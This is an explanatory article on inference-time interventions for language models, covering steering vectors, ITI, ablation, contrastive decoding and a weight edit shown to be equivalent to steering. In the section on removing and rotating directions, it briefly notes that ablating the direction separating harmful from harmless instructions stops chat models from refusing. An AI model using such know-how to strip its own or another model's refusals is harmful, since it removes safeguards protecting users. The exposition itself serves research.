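# Plug-and-play inference-time interventions on language models: how they work, how they combine and how reliable they are

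## What counts as a plug-and-play intervention?

A plug-and-play intervention changes how a language model behaves while it generates text, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). Someone who wants a model to stay closer to a source document, or to stop refusing harmless questions, can retrain it, but this takes data and computing power and produces a new model to maintain. They can instead alter something the model computes as it generates each word, either its internal vectors or the probabilities used to choose the next word. Researchers call such changes inference-time interventions, where "inference" means running a trained model. The label "plug-and-play" also suggests that the change will work with any model and alongside other changes.

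### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions and add the result to the stream. A feed-forward network then takes the updated vector and adds a result of its own:

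m = x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

new x = m + FeedForward(m)

Layers only add to the stream, so a contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, all adding to a stream of 4,096 numbers per position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the stream is the only channel between components in different layers. The stream is therefore an obvious place to intervene, since a vector added after layer 10 becomes part of the input to every later layer.

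After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)), summing over every token v

The software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats this until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, so a 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes. To save computation, the software caches the keys and values (the vectors attention uses to look up earlier positions), so each later pass processes only the newest token.

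The model's weights do not determine how the next token is chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature adjusts the draw by dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax. For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1. They sharpen to 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 0.5 and flatten to 51%, 31% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

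Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, because a likely first word can lead to unlikely continuations. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that it can also get stuck in repetition. Plain sampling avoids this repetition but occasionally draws a token that makes no sense. Many systems therefore add a truncation rule, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw.

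### Where a change can enter

There are five places to intervene in the loop. They differ a good deal in how much access to the model they require and how much extra computation they take.

| Point of intervention | Access needed | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text only | None, though a longer prompt takes longer to process |
| Activations | The weights, or a host that lets users run code inside the forward pass | Usually none |
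| Logits | The full set of next-token scores at every step | None for a fixed adjustment; one per token for each further run that supplies logits |
| Sampling rule | Next-token probabilities, or a setting that the provider exposes | None |
| Choice among finished answers | Text only | Those of K − 1 further complete answers, for K candidates, plus any checking |

Rewriting the prompt is not, strictly speaking, an inference-time intervention, because it changes only the input and not how the model processes it. The table includes it because it is a simpler alternative to all the methods listed below it.

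Activations are the vectors that a model's layers compute for each token position. The most common edit adds a steering vector, a fixed direction that pushes the output towards some behaviour. This takes only a handful of additions, compared with the billions of operations in a forward pass. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) reports that a related edit, a single projection at one layer, added no measurable delay. Preparing an edit takes more work than applying it. The same paper reports that the internal features worth editing must first be found, and He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *HeadEdit* that steering also requires choosing the layer separately for each model.

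At the logits, an intervention adds a score s(w) to each token's logit, multiplied by a strength λ. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) writes out what happens after the softmax:

new p(w) ∝ old p(w) × exp(λ s(w))

Adding 0.69 to one logit thus doubles that token's odds against all the others. The amount of extra computation depends on where s comes from. A fixed penalty on certain words adds almost none. Contrastive decoding, which chooses tokens by the difference between two sets of logits, often needs a second run of the model for every token. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, lists a method that needs even more runs. It combines logits from a prompt without the source document, a prompt with it and a prompt that invites the model to abstain, and it also runs content-free prompts to judge how far to trust each.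 Other contrastive methods avoid the second run by comparing an early and a late layer within a single pass.

Choosing among finished answers requires the least access to the model and usually the most computation. Self-consistency, for example, samples K answers to the same question and returns the most common one, so every query requires K full responses (*The Illusion of Certainty*, 2026). Running them in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

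Users of commercial models are losing access to the interventions in the middle rows of the table. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that providers increasingly withheld next-token distributions, partly for security, and offered settings such as temperature instead. Some models no longer support those settings either. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and the two common truncation settings. Developers on OpenAI's forum have posted error messages about unsupported parameters: temperature in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, and log-probabilities for reasoning models in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. One developer in the second thread still got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. Outsiders who want to edit activations or full logits need a model with public weights, and most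 of the evidence on these methods comes from such models.

### What "no training" can mean

Authors tend to call a method training-free when the main model stays frozen, regardless of how much work went into preparing the intervention. There are three situations, which differ in what they require of anyone who wants to reuse a method.

The purest plug-and-play interventions require no fitting. For example, context-aware decoding runs the model with and without a source document, then raises the probability of the tokens that the document makes more likely. Anyone with the model and the document can use it immediately.

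Other methods keep the model frozen and compute the intervention from examples. To build a steering vector, researchers typically record the model's activations on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. This requires a dataset but no gradient descent, and the resulting vector is only meaningful in the model that produced the activations. He and colleagues' HeadEdit is another such method. It takes pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt, records the model's final hidden state for each answer, and uses a matrix decomposition to find the few directions along which the pairs differ most. During generation, it rescales the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions. It is gradient-free, as they say, but it needs paired answers for every model and task, and a separate set of questions for choosing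 the strength.

The most demanding methods train a separate small model and attach it to the large one. For example, GeDi controls attributes such as toxicity by training small language models and using their predictions to reweight the large model's next-token probabilities.

Huang grades the works in the review on much the same scale: T0 for using existing components directly, T1 for estimating statistics or settings from examples, T2 for fitting an auxiliary model, and T3 for changing the main model's own weights, which puts a method outside the subject. Of the review's 44 core methods, 32 are T0 and 12 are T1. Huang restricted the core to those two grades, so the count can't be used to judge how common fitted auxiliary models are.

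The grading is most useful for methods that seem to need less preparation than they do. Huang puts DoLa, which contrasts the model's final layer with an earlier one, in T1 because its range of candidate layers was chosen using validation data. The 2023 method called Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) adds a simple difference of averages to selected attention heads, but it is in T2 because a linear classifier was trained on every head to decide which ones to select. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ITI and GeDi together as methods that work without weight updates. That is true of the large model's weights, but a reader could wrongly conclude that neither method involves training.

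The term "plug and play" is used no more consistently. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) applies it to GeDi but not to prefix-tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial input vectors for a frozen model. The paper's reason is that every new setting needs a new prefix, but GeDi has to train its small models too. The distinction seems to depend only on how much retraining an author will accept.

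### The case of PPLM

The method that popularised the phrase for language models sits across these categories. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, took the name from earlier work on image generation and applied the idea to GPT-2, in a version with 345 million parameters. Their method, PPLM, starts from Bayes' rule. To get text x with an attribute a, such as a topic or a positive tone, one needs

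p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

The frozen language model supplies p(x). A much smaller attribute model supplies p(a | x), and this is the part that plugs in.

For every token, PPLM runs the language model forward and uses the attribute model to score how well the text being generated fits the attribute. It then backpropagates to find which changes to the cached keys and values would raise the score, and shifts them slightly in that direction. A second term in the update keeps the new next-token distribution close to the original, because without it the text soon degenerates. After three to ten such updates, PPLM runs the model forward once more, blends the new distribution with the old and samples a token. PPLM therefore edits activations, but it takes far more computation than adding a fixed vector.

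Whether PPLM involves training depends on the attribute model. For topics, PPLM uses lists of words, and the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model gives to words on the list. This score has no trained parameters. For sentiment, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier trained on labelled film reviews. The classifier has roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, far fewer than the 345 million in the GPT-2 model used, but they still have to be trained. Because the classifier takes GPT-2's internal representations as its input, it would need fitting again for another model, whereas a word list would need little more than a change of tokens.

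PPLM did work on GPT-2. Human judges found 11.1% of ordinary GPT-2 passages on the requested topic. With PPLM's edits, plus a step that generated several passages and kept the best-scoring one, the figure was 51.7%, ranging from 27% for military topics to 69% for politics. Deliberately provocative prompts led to toxic text 63.6% of the time without PPLM and 4.6% with it. On three plain prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, PPLM lowered the toxic share for two but raised it from 8% to 10% for the third.

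### Two promises

Dathathri and colleagues also claimed that the method applies to any transformer-based text generator and that users can combine controllers freely during generation. These two properties, portability and composability, have been associated with the plug-and-play label ever since.

Inference-time methods are still described as portable. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), calls them typically "model-agnostic", meaning that one can apply them to most decoder-only transformers, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. The same survey says elsewhere that ITI has limited generalizability. Both statements can be true if "can apply" means only that the code will run. One can add a vector of the right length to any residual stream, or a penalty to any set of logits, without changing the behaviour as intended. When He and colleagues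 used contrastive activation addition (CAA), a standard steering method, to reduce refusals of harmless requests, it ran on three models but clearly helped only one. Accuracy, which measured how often a model answered harmless requests and still refused unsafe ones, rose from 60.6% to 69.7% on Qwen3-4B, barely moved on a small Llama model (85.1% to 85.2%) and fell from 65.7% to 64.6% on a small Gemma model. The evidence for PPLM's claim to work on "any transformer" came from GPT-2 alone.

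Composability is an empirical claim in the same way, because the fact that two methods fit together in code doesn't show how they will affect each other's results. The PPLM paper reports a small test of activation edits and best-of-several selection, both separately and together. On topics, the edits alone added 35.8 percentage points and selection alone added 4.7. Together they added 40.6, almost exactly the sum. On sentiment, the separate gains were 20.3 and 22.2 points and the joint gain was 54.4, about 12 more than the sum. With only 90 passages per condition, that surplus could be chance. On the sentiment task, the edits alone also lowered the judges' average fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Adding selection raised it to 3.29, so in this pairing the second method repaired some of the damage done by the first.

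## How does editing activations change the output?

PPLM computes a new edit for every token, which takes several backward passes. Most later methods compute a steering vector once beforehand and then only add it to the activations, so nearly all the work goes into finding the right vector.

### The standard recipe

Suppose someone wants a model to answer in German. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, built a vector for this from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and responses. To make the texts differ in language and as little else as possible, Akar paired each German question and response with its English counterpart. The vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sides, read at a chosen layer and at the second-to-last token:

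v = mean(h over the German texts) − mean(h over the English texts)

During generation, the software replaces the activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards German and a negative one pushes it away.

The subtraction matters because each activation encodes more than the language of the text, such as its topic, its grammar and how far along the answer is. Subtracting cancels what the two sets have in common and leaves every systematic difference between them, including unintended ones. If the German texts also happened to be longer, v would reflect length as well as language.

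Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers. The positive texts give activations (0, 3) and (2, 3), and the negative texts give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (1, 3) and (1, 1), so v = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). The first coordinate varies from text to text, but it does so in the same way in both sets, so it cancels when we subtract.

Now let the model generate with h = (1, 0) and a vocabulary of two tokens, whose logits are simply the two coordinates. Unsteered, the second token has probability

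e⁰ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.27

At strength 1 the activation becomes (1, 2), and the probability rises to

e² / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.73

The second token's probability would be exactly 0.5 at strength 0.5, about 0.95 at strength 2, and about 0.05 at strength −1. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the token's odds by e², or about 7.4.

In the toy model the edit affects the logits directly, but in a real model an edit at layer 14 of 36 first passes through 22 more layers, all of them nonlinear. People who steer models usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space and that moving further along a direction strengthens the concept. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to the second half of that idea, a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added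 at four different strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the result doesn't show that vectors made from averages commonly behave this way. But it does show that adding more of a vector doesn't reliably produce more of the same effect, so a test at strength 2 can't establish what the vector does at strength 6.

### ActAdd, CAA and ITI

Most of the vocabulary for editing activations still comes from three early methods. They differ in how many examples they use, where they read the activations and where they edit them.

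Activation Addition, or ActAdd, needs only one pair of prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, took for instance "Love" and "Hate", padded the shorter prompt until both had the same number of tokens, and subtracted the activations position by position. The result is a short sequence of vectors, one for each position i:

v(i) = h(i; positive prompt) − h(i; negative prompt)

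h'(i) = h(i) + c · v(i)

Turner and colleagues added this vector to the activations of the user's prompt and let the forward pass continue. The change affects later tokens only when they attend to the altered positions. With the love-minus-hate vector, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They chose the layer and the strength c by grid search, and c was usually between 3 and 15. Adding the positive activations without subtracting the negative ones worked less well.

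One of their tests added the activations for "weddings" minus those for a blank, at strength 1, to the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". They generated 200 completions with the edit at each of the model's 48 layers and counted those that contained a word such as "bride" or "marriage". About 2% of unsteered completions did. The share rose above 90% with the edit at layer 6 and declined at later layers, which is hard to reconcile with the same paper's remark that middle layers work best. Counting words is also a lenient test, since a completion can mention a bride and make no sense.

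A single pair brings its own quirks into the vector. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, averages them out over many pairs. As Akar describes it, CAA reads the activations at one layer and at the last token of each text, and takes the mean of the differences over n pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(positive text k) − h(negative text k)], summing over k = 1 to n

h' = h + αv, at every token position during generation

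With complete pairs, the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so this is the method from the German example with the positions fixed. Apart from the number of pairs, CAA differs from ActAdd mainly in adding the vector again at each new token. Representation engineering, a closely related method, collects the same differences but uses principal component analysis to keep only the direction along which they vary most. Akar considers the choice between these constructions unsettled. Im and Li found mean differences better than the alternatives, while Pres and colleagues thought CAA weaker than earlier work had suggested.

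ITI makes its edit earlier, before the attention heads' outputs reach the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted LLaMA-7B to repeat fewer popular misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit such misconceptions, and turned its reference answers into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. ITI's linear classifiers, known as probes, each had to tell true answers from false ones using a single head's activations. Many did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. They kept the top K heads and shifted only those:

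new x = x + Σ Q(j) · [a(j) + α σ(j) θ(j)], summing over heads j

In this formula a(j) is what head j computes, θ(j) is the direction of the shift, σ(j) is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and Q(j) is the matrix that carries the head's output back to the residual stream. For heads outside the top K, θ(j) is zero. Multiplying by σ(j) adjusts the shift to each head, because activations spread much more widely in some heads than in others. With α = 15, every selected head moves by 15 of its own standard deviations. Li and colleagues settled on α = 15 and K = 48, out of the model's 1,024 heads.

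Even with a push as large as fifteen standard deviations, the effect depends on the direction. When Li and colleagues pushed activations by twenty standard deviations in a random direction, the share of true answers barely moved, from 31.6% to 32.3%. Pushing along the direction defined by a trained probe's weights gave only 36.3%, while the difference between the average activations for true and false answers gave 45.1% in the same comparison. Li and colleagues explain this by picturing the true and false activations as two elongated clouds of points. A probe tilts its boundary to separate the clouds as cleanly as possible, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary need not lead from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. A direction that is excellent for detecting truth can therefore be a poor one to push along.

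### ITI's original result

In the run whose answers Li and colleagues published, the share of true answers rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, a net gain of about 187 of the 817 questions, while the share of informative answers fell from 96.7% to 93.3%. They selected heads and directions on one half of the questions and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. Their other set-ups gave lower shares of true answers, with 49.1% averaged over three runs when only 5% of the questions were available for fitting, and the 45.1% mentioned above. These 2023 results suggest a gain of 13 to 23 percentage points on one small base model.

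The fall in informative answers comes from how TruthfulQA scores evasions. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model can get a perfect truth score without answering any questions. As Li and colleagues raised α, the model gave that reply more often, and the product of the truth and informativeness scores first rose and then fell. They therefore left the choice of α to the user, who has to decide how many non-answers to accept.

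Some of the printed answers also show the kind of correction the method was meant to produce. Asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, the unedited model answered that global warming was not happening, while the edited model answered that cold weather tells us nothing about it. But the list of answers that changed from false to true also includes one about Salieri, where the unedited model answered that he killed Mozart and the edited model wrongly answered that the two were not contemporaries. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model graded the answers, and when Li and colleagues had people check a sample, they found that it slightly overestimated truthfulness. Some answers also got worse. Asked which cigarettes doctors recommend, the unedited model answered that doctors recommend quitting, while the edited model answered that they recommend the least harmful brand.

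The same heads, directions and strength also improved multiple-choice accuracy on three other question sets without refitting. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. The edit had evidently captured more than the wording of TruthfulQA. However, GPT-4 wrote plausible falsehoods as the wrong options for the first two sets, and rejecting those is close to what the vector was fitted to do.

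### Removing, rotating and adjusting

Adding αv moves every activation by the same amount, whether or not it already has the target property. With other operations, the change depends on the activation's current value.

Ablation removes a direction altogether. With u as the steering vector scaled to length 1, the edit subtracts however much of u the activation contains:

h' = h − (h · u) u

In the toy model u is (0, 1), so (2, 3) becomes (2, 0) and (1, 0) doesn't change. Researchers have used ablation to stop chat models from refusing requests, by removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. "Removing" is slightly misleading, because the negative texts in the example had a second coordinate of 1. Ablation sets that coordinate to 0, which moves both sets past the negative average to a value neither had before. A milder alternative is to replace the component with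 its average value over ordinary text.

Rotation deals with another problem. Addition usually changes an activation's length: the step from (1, 0) to (1, 2) more than doubles it. Most models rescale the stream to a standard size before each later attention or feed-forward step, so a large added vector shrinks everything else the activation contained. A rotation turns the activation towards u and keeps its length r. If e is the direction of the part of h that is perpendicular to u, then

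h' = r (cos φ · e + sin φ · u)

and the angle φ takes over the role of strength. At φ = 0 this is ablation with the length restored. Turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and makes the two tokens equally likely. A full 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and a probability of 0.73 for the second token, the same as adding v at strength 1. But the first coordinate is now 0, so whatever it encoded is gone. Preserving the length does not preserve the content, and large angles erase more of it than small ones.

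A third possibility is to let the strength depend on the input. A fixed vector that makes a model less toxic also pushes on harmless sentences, where it can only do damage. DSAS (Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering) therefore separates the decision of when to steer from the choice of how. Take any steering method that turns h into f(h). DSAS computes a score s(h) from the current activation, close to 0 where it finds no sign of the unwanted behaviour and higher where it does, and applies only that share of the change:

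h' = h + s(h) · (f(h) − h)

It can do this at several layers at once, with a separate score for each. Computing s(h) requires a detector fitted on labelled examples, and every mistake the detector makes becomes a steering mistake. Ablation is in a sense a simple form of this scheme, with a strength of −(h · u) computed directly from the activation.

An edit can also be limited to some coordinates of the activation. A steering vector for a real model has thousands of entries, and when it is estimated from a few hundred examples, many of them are mostly noise. AUSteer treats each coordinate of a layer's activation separately. It compares two contrasting sets of examples to find the coordinates that consistently differ between them, changes only those, and adapts the size of the change to the input.

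ITI's experiments give some idea of how much selection helps. When Li and colleagues shifted all heads instead of the best 48, the best setting they found gave 37.1% true answers instead of 45.1%. They also tried picking single coordinates by the size of their weights in one large probe. This gave more true answers (55.3%) but a lower combined score for truth and informativeness than whole heads (39.2% against 42.3%), and it disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text about seven times as much. Finer selection helps only if the selection rule is good, and this one relied on probe weights, which had already proved a poor guide to the direction to shift activations.

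### Vectors that stand in for worked examples

The vectors described so far capture a contrast, such as German against English, while function vectors and task vectors capture a task. Both build on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a rule from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model will usually continue with "small" without being told to give opposites. Its activations must therefore represent the rule at some point between processing the examples and producing the answer.

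To build a function vector, researchers run the model on many prompts of this kind and average each attention head's output at the final token. Then they look for the heads that transmit the rule. They take prompts in which the answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer reveal any rule, and insert one head's stored average at a time. If this makes the correct answer much more probable, the head matters. The function vector is the sum of the averages from a small set A of such heads, each first mapped back to the residual stream:

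v = Σ ā(j), summing over heads j in A

Adding v at the last token of a bare "big →" makes the model produce the opposite with no examples in the prompt.

Building a task vector doesn't require searching for heads. Researchers give the model a few worked examples followed by a dummy query, then copy the entire residual stream at the final arrow from one of the middle layers. In a new prompt with a query but no examples, they replace the activation at the arrow with the stored one, so that h' = v. The later layers then apply the rule from the examples to the new query. This works because the middle layers have already condensed the examples into that one position, so the later layers depend little on the examples themselves.

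Neither construction requires a negative set or lengthens the prompt. Both have a narrower purpose than steering vectors. A function vector for opposites encodes which operation to perform on a word, and the first experiments mostly used tasks with one-word answers, such as opposites, capitals and translations. How well these vectors work varies between model families. The term "task vector" can also mean a model's fine-tuned weights minus its original weights, which is an object of a different size and kind.

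### A weight edit that was steering

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics by editing its weights, without gradients or a training loop. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues took this as a sign that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about what the weights do.

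In its long "thinking" mode, the small model repeated itself on 93% of the problems until it reached a limit of 32,768 tokens. After the edit, it did so on 33.1%. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model already scores 44–52% with thinking mode off, which is Qwen's default. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the maths score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The sixfold gain on Qwen therefore came from reducing repetition, which is useful, but the edit added little or no mathematical ability.

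*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reviews the published logs. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight through the model, averaged the residual stream separately over the looping and productive texts, subtracted the productive average from the looping one, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, which took Astra 15 minutes to produce, is a direction u for "the model is looping". The procedure up to this point is standard.

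Astra then put u into the weights. The last step of a feed-forward network multiplies its internal activations a, here 3,584 numbers, by a matrix W, and adds the product to the residual stream. The product is a weighted sum of the columns of W:

Wa = Σ a(k) w(k), summing over columns k

Each column w(k) points partly along u, and to that extent it pushes the model towards looping whenever a(k) is positive. Astra subtracted a multiple of that part:

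new w(k) = w(k) − α (u · w(k)) u

Setting α = 1 on every column ablates u from the layer's contribution, so the layer no longer writes anything along it. On a batch of training problems, doing this at layers 15 and 19 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and α = 3 raised it to 48%. A random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used α = 6 on only the 64 columns per layer that wrote most strongly along u on looping text, and reached 55%. At α = 6, a column that used to add 1 along u subtracts 5 instead.

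Every edited column has changed by some multiple of the same vector u. If v(k) stands for that multiple, and for zero in the columns that Astra left alone, then the whole edit is ΔW = u vᵀ, and the layer's new output is

(W + u vᵀ) a = Wa + (v · a) u

The right-hand side is the old output plus a fixed direction multiplied by a number that depends on the current activations, so the edit is steering with an input-dependent strength. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) drew this conclusion in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* on 17 November and argued that Astra had acted like a clever researcher who applies existing steering techniques to synthetic data. They then trained the vector v while keeping the direction u, and got a better edit than Astra's.

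Barry simplified the search for v instead. Astra had searched for about eight hours, largely by trial and error. Barry wrote the search as a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear conditions. The program pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount, leaves productive tokens almost unchanged, and keeps the total change as small as possible. The resulting edit altered 8 columns per layer instead of 64 and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same evaluation.

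The two analyses differ somewhat about Astra's hand-written texts. Wang and colleagues found that short synthetic examples were substantially better than the model's own output for constructing u. Barry took a direction from the model's own output, labelling the tokens with a simple repetition detector, and lost only about four points on MATH-500 (47.8%). Barry chose v by linear programming and Wang and colleagues did not, so a well-chosen strength may make up for a rougher direction.

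The equivalence is not peculiar to Astra. A layer adds Wa to the stream, and if someone changes the matrix by ΔW, the sum changes by ΔW·a. Anyone who adds ΔW·a to the activation directly produces the same stream, and the later layers cannot tell which of the two happened. What kind of weight edit one needs depends on the kind of steering. A shift that is the same for every token corresponds to a change in a bias, the constant that many layers add to their output. Li and colleagues pointed this out for ITI, whose entire effect at a layer is the constant

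bias = α Σ Q(j) σ(j) θ(j), summing over the selected heads j

and they released a Llama 2 model with the shift built in. A strength that is linear in the activations corresponds to a change like Astra's. Ablating u from the stream everywhere corresponds to replacing every matrix W that writes to the stream by (I − u uᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix.

A weight edit cannot always replace an activation edit. A rotation, or a DSAS score that levels off at 0 and 1, is not linear in the activations, so no fixed change to an existing matrix can reproduce it exactly. A weight edit also applies to every token of every request, whereas ActAdd alters only certain positions in the prompt and CAA can start when the answer begins. Astra's edit changes the weights, so by the definition used so far it is not an inference-time intervention, although the same computation done with a vector would be one.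 A model with edited weights runs in any software that can load it. Using a vector requires access to the forward pass, but the vector can be weakened or switched off from one request to the next.

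## How does editing next-token probabilities change the output?

An edit to the logits comes after the model's last layer, so its effect on the next-token probabilities can be calculated directly. A steering vector affects the logits only through the layers that come after it, which makes it hard to predict which tokens it will favour. The difficulty with editing logits is deciding what to add, because a person can ban a word by hand but can't write out a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step of an answer.

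Contrastive methods get these scores by subtraction, much as steering vectors are computed. They compute the next-token logits twice, changing the model, the prompt or the layer, and use the difference to measure the effect of that change.

### The shared formula

Let z⁺ be the favoured logits and z⁻ the subtracted ones. Most contrastive methods use some version of

new z(w) = z⁺(w) + λ (z⁺(w) − z⁻(w))

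where the weight λ is often between 0.25 and 2. Wang and colleagues use this as the general definition of contrastive decoding in their survey. After the softmax, the added logits multiply probabilities and the subtracted ones divide them:

new p(w) ∝ p⁺(w) × (p⁺(w) / p⁻(w))^λ

At λ = 1, if a token is twice as probable in the favoured run as in the subtracted run, its probability doubles before the software rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

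If the two runs agree on every token's probability, all the ratios are 1 and the favoured distribution doesn't change. If the subtracted run gives every token the same probability, the result is p⁺ raised to the power 1 + λ, which is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + λ). A contrast can therefore make the output more predictable even when the subtracted run contributes no information, so the contrast itself may not be responsible for every gain.

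The method that gave contrastive decoding its name uses a different score. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, left out the leading z⁺ and ranked tokens by the ratio alone:

score(w) = log p⁺(w) − log p⁻(w)

O'Brien and Lewis (2023) note in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the shared formula approaches the pure ratio as λ grows without limit. The two forms differ most where the runs agree. The shared formula then returns the favoured distribution, while the pure ratio gives every token a score of zero, whatever its probability.

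### Keeping implausible tokens out

A small example shows a weakness of both forms. The second column lists the probabilities that the favoured run gives four tokens, and the third lists those from the subtracted run.

| Token | Favoured | Subtracted | Ratio | Shared formula, λ = 1 | The same, with constraint | Pure ratio, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
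| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.1999 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

Token D rises from 1% to about 49%. Both runs give it a low probability, but the subtracted run's is a hundred times lower, and the formula boosts tokens whose probability is high relative to the subtracted run's. If the formula used this ratio alone, without any constraint, D would get about 97%.

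The usual remedy is the plausibility constraint, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced along with the method. It keeps a token only if

p⁺(w) ≥ a × (the highest p⁺ of any token)

and nearly everyone sets a to 0.1. In the example the threshold is 0.05, so D drops out and the other three share its probability. B now leads, which is the kind of change the contrast was meant to make. In the last column C also overtakes A, although the favoured run considers A more than twice as likely. Under the pure ratio, the favoured run's own preferences count only in deciding which tokens survive.

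Li, Holtzman and colleagues found the same problem in real models. At a point where "1961" and "Hawaii" were sensible continuations, "NetMessage" had the highest ratio. The large model gave it a probability of 3 in a billion, and the small model gave it a probability about 40,000 times lower. When they removed the constraint from GPT-2 XL, its score on MAUVE, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

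The constraint also corrects the opposite error. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the fragment that completes "unicorn". The ratio of their probabilities is then close to 1, so worse continuations can score higher. But with a = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.099, and the remaining tokens share only 1%, so only the correct fragment passes. At this setting, whenever the favoured model gives a token a probability above 10/11, or about 91%, the constraint excludes every other token and the contrast can't change the choice.

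An ordinary truncation rule gives some methods similar protection, provided it is applied to the unedited probabilities. In the example, a top-p cut on the edited distribution would keep D, because the edit has made it the most probable token.

### A large model and a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues contrasted a large model with the smallest one in its family, for example OPT-13B with OPT-125M. Both tend to repeat themselves and drift off topic, but the small model does so more, so tokens that lead to repetition or drift get a low ratio of large-model to small-model probability. When human judges compared news, encyclopedia and story passages, they picked contrastive decoding as more coherent 2.6 times as often as top-p sampling.

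O'Brien and Lewis applied the idea to reasoning, with LLaMA-65B as the favoured model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model subtracted. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, accuracy depended heavily on the weight:

| λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of LLaMA-65B | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

A weight of 1 is therefore worse than no contrast on this task. The three smaller LLaMA models in the same test did best at a weight of 0.5, but at 1 they still beat their baselines by 0.3 to 6.8 points.

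The choice of small model can also reverse the result. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried contrastive decoding on the same benchmark with the same 65B model, but subtracted LLaMA-7B, and accuracy fell from 51.2% to 44.0%. O'Brien and Lewis also found that subtracting a model of that size did harm. This is probably because a 7B model can already do some of the reasoning, so subtracting it penalises steps the large model needs. A subtracted model can also be too weak. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues subtracted a simple model of three-word sequences, the MAUVE score was only 0.73, because the simple model's mistakes had little in common with the large model's.

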